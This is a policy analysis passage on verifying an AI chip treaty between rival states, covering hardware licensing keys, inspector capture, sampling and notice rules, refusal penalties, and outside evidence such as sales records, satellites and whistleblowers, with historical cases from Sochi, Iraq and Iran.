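If the United States held keys to Chinese chips and China held keys to American ones, each could retaliate if the other misused its keys. But they would not have equal amounts at stake. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips for 2026 have about 26 times the combined capacity of Huawei's, although many of Nvidia's will go to other countries. The United States might decide that it was giving away far more leverage than it received. In a crisis, each government might also want to switch off the other's chips before its own were switched off.

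Aarne and Petrie see more promise in having each bloc build the physical enclosures for the other's chips, since the builder would have every reason to make them hard to open. They advise against doing the same with the security processor, because the bloc that built it could plant a flaw in the licensing mechanism and use it to restrict the other's chips.

For that part, Aarne and Petrie consider using two processors, one from each bloc, running the same instructions. The device would lock if their outputs differed. Neither bloc could approve a forbidden operation alone, but either could stop the device by making its own processor give a different output. The two processors would also need an enclosure that both sides trusted, perhaps with one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. Aarne and Petrie think it would be tolerable for security to rise from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost.

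To prevent one state from blocking a chip, the treaty could divide the activation key among several states. Cryptographers call this threshold signing. Allen and colleagues describe how a set number of parties can sign together without assembling the complete key, a method that companies already use to protect cryptocurrency. If *n* parties hold shares and *t* must take part, any *n* − *t* + 1 of them can block a signature.

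| Shares | Needed to activate a chip | Enough to block activation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |

If a key is split into five shares and three are needed to use it, a host state and one ally couldn't activate hidden chips by themselves, and the inspecting party and one ally couldn't shut off legal ones. If the United States, China and one ally of each held a share, the country holding the fifth would decide every dispute between the two sides, and both would put it under great pressure.

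The parties would have to create their shares of the key jointly, because a state that generated the whole key and handed out the shares could keep a copy and ignore the vote. The chips would also have to reject every other key, including the designer's, so the inspecting party would again need to check the design and test a sample.

The treaty must also specify what happens when the holders can't agree. If licences expire by default, three of the five could shut down a country's data centres by refusing to sign. If chips keep running unless three holders sign an order to stop, a deadlock doesn't harm legal users, but hidden chips also keep running. Even a signed order may never reach the hidden chips, since the host state can keep them off any network that would deliver it.

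## Inspectors the host state can influence

Even with keys, tags and signed registries, people have to choose the wafers for a yield test, watch the factory enrol its chips and confirm that a chip listed as destroyed no longer exists. The host state can influence these people at four points.

| Point of influence | What the host state can do | Possible remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the job | Appoint loyal staff, reject foreign experts, delay visas | Limits on rejections, mixed-nationality teams, rotation |
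| What inspectors see, and when | Choose the sample, close rooms, insist on long notice | Selection by the inspecting party, short notice |
| Which equipment they use | Supply rigged instruments or tamper with honest ones | Duplicate devices, one to use and one to take apart |
| What they report | Reward, threaten or mislead the people who write the findings | Analysis abroad, readings sent out before inspectors leave |

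The host state can influence its own officials at every stage, because it pays them, promotes them and can prosecute them. Foreign inspectors have another employer, but they can't work without visas, escorts and permission to enter buildings from the host state.

### The Sochi laboratory

At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, a Russian laboratory tested the athletes for banned drugs. Each athlete's urine went into two bottles, A and B. The laboratory tested the A sample and kept the B sample sealed in case anyone disputed the result. The bottles were supposed to be impossible to open without visibly breaking the cap.

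WADA (2016) published the first of two reports on the scheme by Richard McLaren in July of that year. McLaren found that Russia's Ministry of Sport had directed the swapping of samples. The Federal Security Service (FSB), the state centre that prepares national teams, and the Sochi and Moscow laboratories had all taken part. McLaren, in *McLaren Report*, reconstructed the procedure with the help of Rodchenkov, the Moscow laboratory's former director:

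1. Before the Games, athletes on a protected list gave clean urine, which officials froze.
2. During the Games, officials found out which of these athletes had given samples that day and thawed their clean urine.
3. At night, laboratory staff passed the bottles through a hole in the wall to a room outside the secure area. FSB officers opened the sealed ones without obvious damage.
4. Staff poured in the clean urine, adjusted to match what the testers had noted when the athlete gave the sample.
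5. The bottles went back through the wall, and the laboratory tested them.

The tests themselves could be perfectly accurate, so better instruments would not have helped.

The scheme depended on knowing the athletes' names early enough for the frozen urine to thaw. Sports Integrity Initiative's *The trouble with Ostarine* quotes McLaren's explanation that it had to thaw naturally because heating could spoil it. Rodchenkov said an FSB agent at each testing station passed on the forms of protected athletes. In his second report, McLaren wrote that he did not know how the official in charge had learned the names.

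The FSB's method had already been tried in 2013, at the university games in Kazan and the athletics world championships in Moscow, according to Cyclingnews' *Codename Duchess*. The independent observers WADA sent to Sochi did not notice the swaps. Afterwards swapping became routine at the Moscow laboratory, at five to 20 samples a month, McLaren told FasterSkier. It ended in December 2014, when the German broadcaster ARD reported on Russian doping and WADA visited the laboratory. WADA had asked the laboratory to preserve its samples, but Rodchenkov had 1,417 destroyed before the visit.

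The Sochi swaps became public in May 2016, when Rodchenkov, who had moved to the United States, described them to *The New York Times*. By then the Sochi bottles were in storage in Lausanne, where Russia could not reach them. McLaren (2016), in *Report to the President of WADA by the Independent Person*, added forensic evidence that December. Examiners checked 44 samples and found scratches inside the bottle caps of those from 12 medal winners. Some samples contained more salt than a human body can produce, and two from female ice hockey players contained male DNA.

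The bottles held evidence of the tampering, but nobody outside Russia looked inside the caps for two years. A tamper-evident enclosure around an AI chip would have the same weakness if inspectors only glanced at the seal. The forensic evidence also had limits, and in 2018 the Court of Arbitration for Sport overturned sanctions against 28 Russian athletes who competed at Sochi because there was not enough evidence against them individually.

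If a national laboratory imaged chips for a treaty, the host state could likewise swap the chips on the way to the microscope. Inspectors would need to keep each chip in their own custody from when they chose it until the imaging was finished.

### Choosing the inspectors

Recruiting foreign inspectors to a scheme like this would be riskier for a host state than using its own staff, but it may not have to recruit them if it can decide which ones come. Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) let a state object to individual inspectors, and in September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several at once. Rafael Grossi, who heads the agency, said in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran* (2023) that this removed about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors for the country, including experts in uranium enrichment. He condemned the decision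 but acknowledged that the agreement formally permitted it.

Iran's foreign ministry called the exclusion of inspectors retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023). Reuters' *Iran's barring of inspectors is serious blow to IAEA's work, Grossi says* (2023) reported that two months later Grossi still called it a "very serious blow" to the agency's work.

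A host state could weaken a chip inspectorate while accepting most of its inspectors. Suppose the inspectorate had 100 people and only 12 could compare a circuit with its layout. If the state rejected those 12, nobody left could make the comparison, yet the state could point out that it had accepted 88% of the staff.

An inspectorate can also lose experts over small mistakes. After visiting Iran's Fordow enrichment plant in May 2025, two IAEA inspectors took some pages describing its interior to Vienna instead of leaving them in the agency's office at the site. The agency returned the pages within two weeks and said the incident had not compromised the plant's security. Iran still rejected both inspectors that August, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Chip inspectors would handle design files worth billions of dollars, so a treaty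 would need strict confidentiality rules, and the host state could use any breach to remove an inspector.

A treaty could let each state reject only a few inspectors a year and require it to accept a replacement with the same skills for each one. IAEA agreements are looser and let the head of the agency refer repeated rejections to its board if they impede inspections.

A host state will find it harder to corrupt a whole inspection team if the members come from different countries. If it had a one in ten chance of corrupting each inspector, and those chances were independent, it would have a one in 10,000 chance of corrupting all four members of a team. In practice the chances are not independent, since the team shares a hotel, escorts and perhaps a local interpreter. A mixed team helps only if each member can report separately. The host state may also try to exclude a nationality, as Iraq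 did in November 1997 when it expelled the American members of a UN weapons inspection team. The UN withdrew most of their colleagues in response, which upheld the principle that a host state can't exclude inspectors by nationality but left very few inspectors to do the work.

Rotating inspectors gives the host state less time to befriend or threaten them. It also loses experience, and the inspectors Iran rejected were valuable because they were so experienced. An inspectorate could keep its specialists for many years but move them between countries, so that an expert on chip yield spends one year at Chinese factories and the next at American ones.

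### Who chooses the sample

If 100 of a data centre's 10,000 chips are irregular, perhaps because they carry duplicate identifiers, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But if the operator chooses which chips to bring to the inspectors, the inspectors may find no irregular ones, even if they check 3,000.

The host state can get the same result without interfering in how inspectors pick the sample. It could put all 100 irregular chips in one hall and close that hall for maintenance. The inspectors could then choose freely among the other chips and truthfully report that they had chosen the whole sample themselves. To prevent this, they would need a complete floor plan and the right to seal the closed hall until they could return.

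Advance notice also gives the host state time to change what inspectors sample. In the table, the irregular chips are in 13 servers, and technicians need half an hour to replace each server with an ordinary one.

| Notice before inspectors arrive | Irregular chips still there | Chance that 300 random chips include one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 95% |
| 2 hours | 68 | 87% |
| 5 hours | 20 | 46% |
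| 7 hours | 0 | 0% |

The IAEA's Additional Protocol, a stronger set of inspection rules that states can accept, normally requires 24 hours' notice for extra visits. It allows two hours' notice if inspectors are already at the site for another reason. In this example, two hours' notice would preserve most of the chance of discovery, but 24 hours would give the operator more than enough time to avoid discovery.

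Inspectors have to live nearby to arrive within two hours, so the host state can watch which way their car goes. Fetter and Garwin recommend timing visits to suit the inspecting party's intelligence sources and, ideally, halting activity at the site until the inspection is over. Removing servers during the halt would itself be a violation, and might be easier to notice than the irregular chips.

### The sites Iran lets inspectors visit

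Since June 2025, Iran has shown how much a government can restrict inspections while still admitting inspectors. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June, and the United States joined the attacks on 22 June. The IAEA itself decided to stop inspections and then withdraw its staff for safety reasons. In July, Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. In August, it proposed deciding on visits to undamaged facilities case by case and negotiating access to damaged ones only after submitting a report on them.

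Iran and the IAEA agreed on procedures in Cairo in September. Grossi told the agency's board that by November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities (IAEA 2025). Iran ended the Cairo agreement on 20 November, the day the board passed a resolution demanding more information. Even so, inspectors had visited nearly all the undamaged facilities at least once by February 2026, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*.

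The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) lists 22 declared nuclear facilities, but inspectors entered only the Bushehr power plant during the period it covers. ABC News' *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's sites* (2026) reported that in June Grossi expected inspectors to visit the enrichment sites under an interim deal between the United States and Iran. Those visits had not taken place by 19 November, when Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reported that Bushehr was again the only place inspected in the latest quarter.

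Bushehr runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5%. The IAEA is much more worried about 440.9 kilograms of Iranian uranium enriched to as much as 60%, close to the 90% typical of weapons. Its guidelines call for checking such material every month, but inspectors have not seen it since before the June 2025 attacks. They also don't know the exact location of a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Even thorough inspections at Bushehr give the agency no information about the 60% stockpile or the Isfahan plant.

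A host state could welcome chip inspectors to a data centre that serves banks and shops while keeping them out of the one they most need to see. Reports under a treaty should therefore give the share of accountable chips that inspectors could have chosen to examine, as well as the number of visits.

### American checks in China

The US Bureau of Industry and Security sends officers to foreign buyers of controlled American goods to confirm that the buyers still have the goods and use them as promised. In China, the officers need government approval, under a 2004 understanding between the two countries. They must also visit within 180 days of shipment, whereas in other countries they have up to five years, according to *House 90 Day Review Report Calls for Win at All Costs Approach* (2024).

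AI chips stay useful for years, so a buyer could keep them at the approved address for 180 days, pass the check and then move them. A congressional committee wanted Washington to renegotiate the arrangement because it prevents the bureau from checking on its own terms and schedule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export control reforms sought by key lawmaker*.

Some of the weaknesses are on the American side. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 642 checks on goods sent to China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, or about one for every 14,600 exports. Most exports are not sensitive, so the low rate matters less than how the bureau handled the checks it selected. It never carried out 23 of them, and its managers learned this only from the auditors. After 13 checks with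 unsatisfactory results, staff failed to put the Chinese companies involved on a watch list.

The Bureau of Industry and Security also chose its targets haphazardly. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which covered goods that might reach Russia or Belarus, found that one specialist looked for suspicious shipments from the past 12 months while another went back five years. Most of the specialists interviewed did not know or use the bureau's targeting guide. Letting the inspecting party choose targets keeps that choice from the host state, but the inspecting party still has to choose well.

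Inspectors may not want to find violations if they also promote exports. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2025 that trade officials could promote American exports to a foreign firearms distributor and later have to inspect the same distributor. A bad result could lead to restrictions on exports they had helped arrange. Officials who promote AI chip sales abroad should not also check where the chips went.

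Someone still has to visit in person. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* reported that the two approved buyers had empty offices and unknown addresses, which a well-prepared application would not reveal.

### Equipment that both sides distrust

Inspectors need instruments to read a chip's tag, measure its electrical fingerprint or time a calculation. The host state can rig the readings if it supplies the instruments, but it may suspect that instruments brought by the inspecting party record design secrets or copy data from the servers.

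Nuclear inspectors have the same problem with warheads. A radiation detector can confirm that a container holds weapons-grade plutonium, but the full measurement would also reveal details of the weapon's design. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on detectors with an information barrier, which hides the measurement and displays only a green or red light. This protects the design, but the host state may have rigged the light to turn green. Specialists call the host state's check that nothing leaks "certification" and the inspector's check that the reading is genuine "authentication". Hiding more of what a device does makes it easier to certify but tends to make it harder to authenticate.

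Supplying each device in duplicate helps with both. Fetter and Garwin proposed it for tags, and for instruments it could work like this:

1. The two sides agree on a design, and one of them builds two identical units.
2. The other side decides at random which unit to use and which to take apart.
3. The unit in use stays at the site under both sides' seals, because it may have recorded secrets.

If the host state builds the devices and rigs one of the two, the inspecting party has a 50% chance of taking apart the rigged one. A host state that tries this at every visit will succeed once, on average, before it is caught, and has about a 3% chance of getting through five visits. If it rigs both units, it will be caught the first time, provided that the examiners can recognise the change. They may not be able to with modern chips, as the failures to find altered cells at 28 nanometres showed.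 Taking apart the spare also can't reveal later tampering with the other unit, so inspectors must watch that unit or seal it well.

Simpler electronics are easier to examine. In 2019, the researchers Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built a prototype radiation detector around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple II. Its structures are large enough to see under an ordinary microscope, and nobody in the 1970s had a reason to tamper with the chip to defeat a future arms inspection. A tag reader could use such old parts, but timing a modern AI chip or analysing its network traffic would need faster electronics.

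The host state can also defeat a trustworthy device by making it unreliable. Fetter and Garwin warn that a state might deliberately cause false alarms before moving illegal weapons, so that inspectors dismiss the real alarm as another fault. In a data centre, heat, vibration and unstable power could all cause false alarms that look like the result of poor maintenance. The treaty should therefore require a visit after a set number of failures, whatever their cause.

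### Why video is easier to stage than a visit

Remote video would save inspectors a lot of travel, but it would also let the host state prepare everything in view of the camera and hide everything else. The operator could play an old recording, film a similar room in another building or alter the picture with software. Inspectors on site can open a side door, follow a cable, feel whether a server is warm and ask for a chip that the host state didn't expect them to choose. To mislead them, the host state has to fake the whole building and keep it consistent for hours.

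Requests made during the call help a little. Inspectors could ask the operator to unplug a particular server and watch its network traffic stop, which would be hard to fake with an old recording, but this wouldn't prove that the server was in the right building. A sealed camera that belongs to the inspectorate and signs each image with the time provides much better evidence, because the host state can't easily replace the images later. But the camera records only what is in front of it, and it works only as long as the host state tolerates it. Iran removed 27 of the IAEA's cameras in June 2022.

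Video is most useful between visits. Once inspectors have counted the chips in a room and placed the cameras themselves, the images need to show only that nobody has carried anything in or out.

### From the inspection to the report

After a visit, other people handle the inspectors' findings, and they may lose the notes, soften a sentence or dismiss an odd reading as a mistake. The Commerce Department's auditors found that evidence from inspections did not always reach the supervisors who decided the final rating.

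Inspectors can protect raw readings by sending a hash of them to several governments before leaving the building. The hash would then reveal any later change to the readings, just as countersigning reveals an official's edits to a registry. Inspectors who disagree with the team's conclusion should be able to attach their own. Neither measure helps if an inspector ignores something and never writes it down.

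An inspectorate's leaders may soften a report even if nobody has bribed or threatened them, because they need the host state's permission for the next visit and a blunt report could lose it. The treaty could reduce this temptation by requiring basic figures, such as the number of chips that failed a test, to go straight to every party while the inspectorate prepares its judgement.

Analysing chips abroad puts the laboratory out of the host state's reach, as storage in Lausanne did for the Sochi bottles. The IAEA sends coded samples to laboratories in several countries, so the analysts don't know where a sample came from. An analyst would recognise a Huawei or Nvidia chip, so codes could conceal only which site it came from. The host state would also object to a rival taking its newest chips home. A laboratory in a third country, with scientists from both sides present, may be the best compromise,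 though both governments would then try to influence the third country.

Inspection reports should allow for an inconclusive result. The Bureau of Industry and Security rates a check as "unverified" if its officers couldn't complete it, for example because they couldn't get in or couldn't find the company. Of 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, it rated 544 as favourable, 38 as unfavourable and 94 as unverified. Officers were unable to complete a check more than twice as often as they found signs of a violation.

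### When the host state refuses

Fetter and Garwin warned that a cheating state would rather refuse a visit than let inspectors find proof. Inspectors may then have only the refusal as evidence.

A refusal is stronger evidence of cheating when honest states rarely refuse. Suppose the inspecting party thinks there is a 10% chance that the host state is cheating, and that a cheating state would refuse a particular visit 60% of the time. A refusal then raises the estimated chance of cheating to 57% if an honest state would refuse 5% of the time, but only to 14% if an honest state would refuse 40% of the time. Rules that let the host state cover screens and lock away documents therefore also help the inspecting party, because they leave an honest state with fewer reasons to refuse.

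Iran's refusal is hard to interpret, because a country hiding uranium to build a bomb would refuse inspections, but so might one that feared inspectors would reveal the next target. Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss inspections while the US president was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities, and complained that the United States was offering up to $20 million for information about its programme. According to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, said that holding Iran responsible for the disruption blamed the victim for the aggressor's actions. The four Western governments answered that there was no technical obstacle to a visit, which is true on the IAEA's account but doesn't remove the fear of an attack. Whatever Iran's motive, nobody outside the country can verify where the uranium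 is.

Treaties can penalize a refusal without determining the motive. Under the World Anti-Doping Code, an athlete who refuses a test normally faces the same four-year ban as one who doped intentionally. American export controls have had a comparable rule since October 2022. Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* describes two deadlines. If a check has not taken place within 60 days, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) puts the company on its Unverified List. If the host government still prevents the check after another 60 days, BIS starts moving the company to the Entity List, which brings much tougher restrictions.

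Chinese cooperation improved quickly. By December 2022, a senior US official had noticed a "change in attitude" at China's Ministry of Commerce, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022). Another official said that China had allowed no checks for more than two years before the rule, and that the bureau completed over 130 in the year after it, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024). The auditors' totals show 62 to 84 checks a year even before the rule, but they include Hong Kong. China also lifted its pandemic travel restrictions in January 2023, which probably explains some of the increase, but not the change in attitude the official had noticed by December. Companies that passed could be removed from the Unverified List, and *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens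 of High Tech Chinese Companies* reported that the bureau removed 27 in one round.

LexBlog reported that the bureau moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List because their government would not cooperate. Russia had by then lost legal access to much of the technology in question, so it had little left to lose from the penalty, whereas Chinese companies had far more.

In a chip treaty, the deadlines would have to be much shorter, because even 100 hidden H100s could reach the draft treaty's training limit in two 60-day periods. The treaty could also base the penalty on a chip count. If the host state refused a visit to a building with a 20-megawatt power supply, the treaty could count the building as full of undeclared chips. At about 1.4 kilowatts for each H100, including cooling and other equipment, that would be roughly 14,000 chips. The host state would have to switch off the same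 number elsewhere, though an honest state could end the penalty by letting inspectors in.

Penalties can also reduce inspectors' access. On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran had failed to comply with its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked the next day, and inspectors have not been back to the bombed sites. After the board's resolution that November, Iran ended the Cairo agreement. The board's decisions were not the only cause, and the attacks damaged the inspections far more than any resolution did. But a government has little reason to admit inspectors if it expects to be punished either way.

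A host state with a seat on the draft chip treaty's Executive Council might also be able to block a challenge inspection of its own territory, because the council acts by consensus. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the members of its Executive Council vote to stop it within 12 hours. No state requested one in the convention's first 25 years, partly because publicly accusing another government and then finding nothing would be embarrassing.

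## Evidence from outside the host state's control

If one government runs the factory, keeps the registry and employs the inspectors, it can hide chips while keeping all three checks consistent. The factory can understate its yield, the registry can omit the surplus chips, and the inspectors can visit only the buildings on the registry's list.

If three independent checks each miss 20% of violations, only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of violations get past all of them. But suppose there is a 30% chance that the government has captured all three, in which case they miss everything. The overall miss rate is then:

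0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.008 = 0.306, or about 31%

Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Two backup generators in the same basement are no help in a flood, however reliable each one is.

| Checks in use | Violations missed |
|---|---|
| Three that the state may have captured | 31% |
| Ten that the state may have captured | 30% |
| Three that the state may have captured, plus one it can't reach that misses 60% | 18% |

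A poor check outside the state's reach is therefore worth more than seven more good checks within it. Capture also makes a clean result less reassuring. If the inspecting party initially thinks there is a 10% chance of cheating, three clean results should lower that to less than 0.1% if the checks are independent, but only to about 3% if there is a 30% chance of capture. Nobody would know the chance of capture, so the inspecting party needs some evidence that the host state never held.

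### Sales records from before the treaty

Inspectors need to know how many chips a state had on the day the treaty took effect. The state will declare a number, and inspectors can test it against foreign companies' sales records. The companies wrote these records before there was a treaty to violate, and keep them in another country.

UN inspectors used this method in Iraq in 1995. Foreign suppliers' records showed that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, which laboratories use to grow bacteria, and Iraq could not account for some 17 tonnes of it. That July, Iraq admitted producing biological warfare agents. But it had also destroyed weapons material without keeping proper records, and in 2003 the United States and Britain took the remaining gaps as signs of weapons that turned out not to exist. Missing chips would be just as ambiguous, because their owner may have hidden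 or discarded them.

Koopmanschap and Barten reported in July 2026 that there were 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Of these, 15.7 million could be traced to the companies that owned them, and researchers had found the facilities that housed 15%. All three figures come from Epoch AI, whose own pages show that they are less useful for an inventory than they sound.

The 20.2 million figure appears to measure computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly 25% of the world total, so the total is about 20 million H100-equivalents. The number of physical chips is different, since a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents by the conversion in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Inspectors have to find and tag physical chips, so they would need a separate count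 for each chip model.

Epoch AI also estimated who owns the 15.7 million chips, rather than tracing them to their buyers. Its *Methodology* starts from Nvidia's statements that its largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. It divides that revenue among the companies using analysts' estimates, then checks the results for Microsoft and Meta against their spending on equipment. This gives a fair idea of how much Microsoft owns, but doesn't identify individual chips.

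The other 4.5 million H100-equivalents consist of 1.12 million attributed to China and 3.36 million belonging to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million, which they treat as an approximate limit on the largest hidden cluster. That limit is shaky because a single error in the ownership data can be as large. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI removed about a million H100-equivalents from the "Other" owners in April 2026 because it had not properly subtracted Oracle's chips.

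The 15% coverage figure is out of date. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gave it for 13 large American sites, which held 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by then. The same sites would hold about 12% of a total of 20.2 million. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database now estimates that the database covered 46% of deployed capacity as of 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Most of the sites are still in the United States.

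### What the numbers allow a state to hide

The figure of 1.12 million H100-equivalents for China excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates at between 290,000 and 1.6 million through 2025, with a median of 660,000. China could therefore have had between 1.4 million and 2.7 million at the end of 2025, before allowing for errors in the official figure. If China were the host state and declared the lower total when the upper one was true, public evidence could not prove the declaration false. The difference is about one and a half times the capacity that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

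The estimate is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Indictments and press investigations point to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI assumes that somewhere between 10% and 80% of diversion is discovered. It also made an estimate from the number of dealers in China and the amount each sells. The median estimates were 530,000 from the diversion method and 700,000 from the resale method, which are reasonably close given how uncertain both methods are.

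Sales records are more useful when someone compares them with a count on site. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The site count alone would not have shown that about 50,000 were missing. The missing processors may have gone to China, though this remains an allegation.

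Governments could get much better records than Epoch AI has. A treaty could require chip and server companies to hand over shipment lists with serial numbers, then count every chip sold to the host state as still there unless the state could produce its remains or proof of export. That would put the burden of proof on the party that knows what happened. It would also punish honest owners who scrapped chips years ago and kept no proof, so the treaty might have to accept some unproven losses. If a state had bought a million chips and the treaty excused 5% of them, the state could hide 50,000.

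When the United States is the host state, Nvidia's sales records no longer count as outside evidence. Google's chips are even harder to check, because Google buys most of them for its own use through another American company, Broadcom. Chinese inspectors would depend mainly on records from the Taiwanese and Korean suppliers.

### Exports of memory and factory equipment

Records of foreign companies' sales of memory and lithography machines help inspectors check how many chips a host state makes for itself. If Korean companies sold the state enough high-bandwidth memory for 200,000 processors and it declares 150,000, it has to explain what happened to the remaining memory. Inspectors can also check the locations of exported lithography machines, which should all be in declared factories. A missing machine could point to a secret production line, but this check wouldn't reveal that a declared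 factory understates its yield. Both kinds of record are less useful when the host state has old stocks of memory or machines, or can make its own.

Customs data can reveal trade that went through a third country. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling. But the larger figure came from China's customs service. A Chinese government that wanted to hide these imports from a treaty inspectorate could eliminate the gap by reporting $0.6 billion as well.

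Documents also reveal only goods that someone described properly. C4ADS (2026), a US research organisation, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia processors, worth about $13.4 million in total, that were diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. It said the true volume was almost certainly higher, because it had only six months of government records and counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the documents.

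Outside records can at least be checked against one another. According to customs-based estimates, about 10% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 is in China, whereas the ownership estimates gave Chinese companies just over 5%. Adding the median estimate for smuggled chips raises the ownership figure to about 9%, so smuggling may explain most of the difference, although the two estimates may not cover the same period.

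### Satellites and power data

Satellites can photograph a site without the host state's permission. Epoch AI recognises AI data centres by the combination of cooling units around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation.

These features become less distinctive as sites get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten describe what an analyst would see:

| H100-equivalents | Power | View from above |
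|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building of only about 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit for reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, but acknowledge that this figure rests on a single study by the researcher Joshua Clymer. The image-recognition software he tested found every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four misses are too few to establish a limit, and intelligence agencies with better images may detect smaller data centres.

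Larger sites aren't always easy to find either. Epoch AI notes that one of Amazon's standard data centres can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious cooling fans outside. Amazon wasn't trying to hide these sites, but a state that wanted to hide its own could copy the design. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips produce more heat. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could be hidden deliberately, though a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

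Analysts also rarely start with a satellite image. Epoch AI gets many of its leads from company announcements, news stories and local building permits, all of which a government can suppress. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch AI's data, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because so little information is available. Outside researchers have still studied some Chinese sites. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which it lists at 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Horinger would therefore have nearly 80,000.

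Analysts can also use satellite images to check what a state declares about a known site, because chips can't run without enough cooling. Epoch AI counts the fans, estimates how much heat they can remove and calculates the power available for computing. It expects this estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. So if a state declares 100,000 chips at a site that has 130,000, the cooling equipment may well look consistent with the declaration.

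Electricity records are less independent, since the host state can control the utility or build its own generators. A steady 10-megawatt load could come from a cryptocurrency mine, a paper mill or a chemical plant as well as a data centre. Ansari points out that no published study gives the false-alarm rate for detecting AI training from power consumption.

A host state that knows the 10-megawatt limit can keep each site below it. The 180,000 chips that the factory in the production example hides in a year equal about 106,000 H100s, which would fit into 12 sites of roughly 9,000 each. The sites could work together on one training run if distributed training advances as Scher and Thiergart expect. But having more sites gives others more chances to find one. If each site had an independent 5% chance of discovery, the chance of somebody finding at least one of the 12 would be 46%.

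### Intelligence agencies

Intelligence agencies can combine satellite images with intercepted messages, stolen documents and human sources. In September 2009, the United States, Britain and France revealed that Iran was building a secret enrichment plant at Fordow, which they had been watching for some time. Iran had told the IAEA about it only days earlier.

A chip cluster gives off few signals for its size. During training, the heaviest traffic passes between chips inside the building, and the operator can cut off the outside connection or disguise the little traffic that leaves. Koopmanschap and Barten add that vibration and noise sensors could help confirm an underground site, but someone has to place them nearby first, so they are of little use for searching a whole country.

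Intelligence is also hard to use in public. An agency may refuse to show an intercepted message because doing so would expose its source, and the host state can say the accusation is made up. Baker and colleagues list the difficulty third parties have in verifying intelligence as one of its main drawbacks. An agency can instead tell inspectors which building to ask to visit. If they get in, they can collect evidence that everyone can examine, and if the host state turns them away, other governments can at least see the refusal.

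### Whistleblowers

Someone who worked on a hidden programme can supply facts that satellites and sales records can't, such as a factory's true yield or the address of a building. Baker and colleagues propose giving staff a way to report violations and a reason to do so. Reports would be confidential and limited to treaty matters, so an engineer could reveal an undeclared cluster without publishing a chip's design. Inspectors would also interview staff and look for contradictions between their accounts. Better lie detection might help, although Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse it.

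These programmes are attractive because they need no new technology and can cover every part of a treaty, including chip production. Scher and Thiergart also consider them likely to be effective. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

Whether someone reports a violation also depends on what the state can do to them. A government that imprisons informants or threatens their families may deter nearly everyone. The table shows the chance that at least one person reports a violation, assuming each decides independently.

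| People who know | Chance that each reports | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1% | 99% |
| 500 | 0.1% | 39% |
| 50 | 1% | 39% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 5% |

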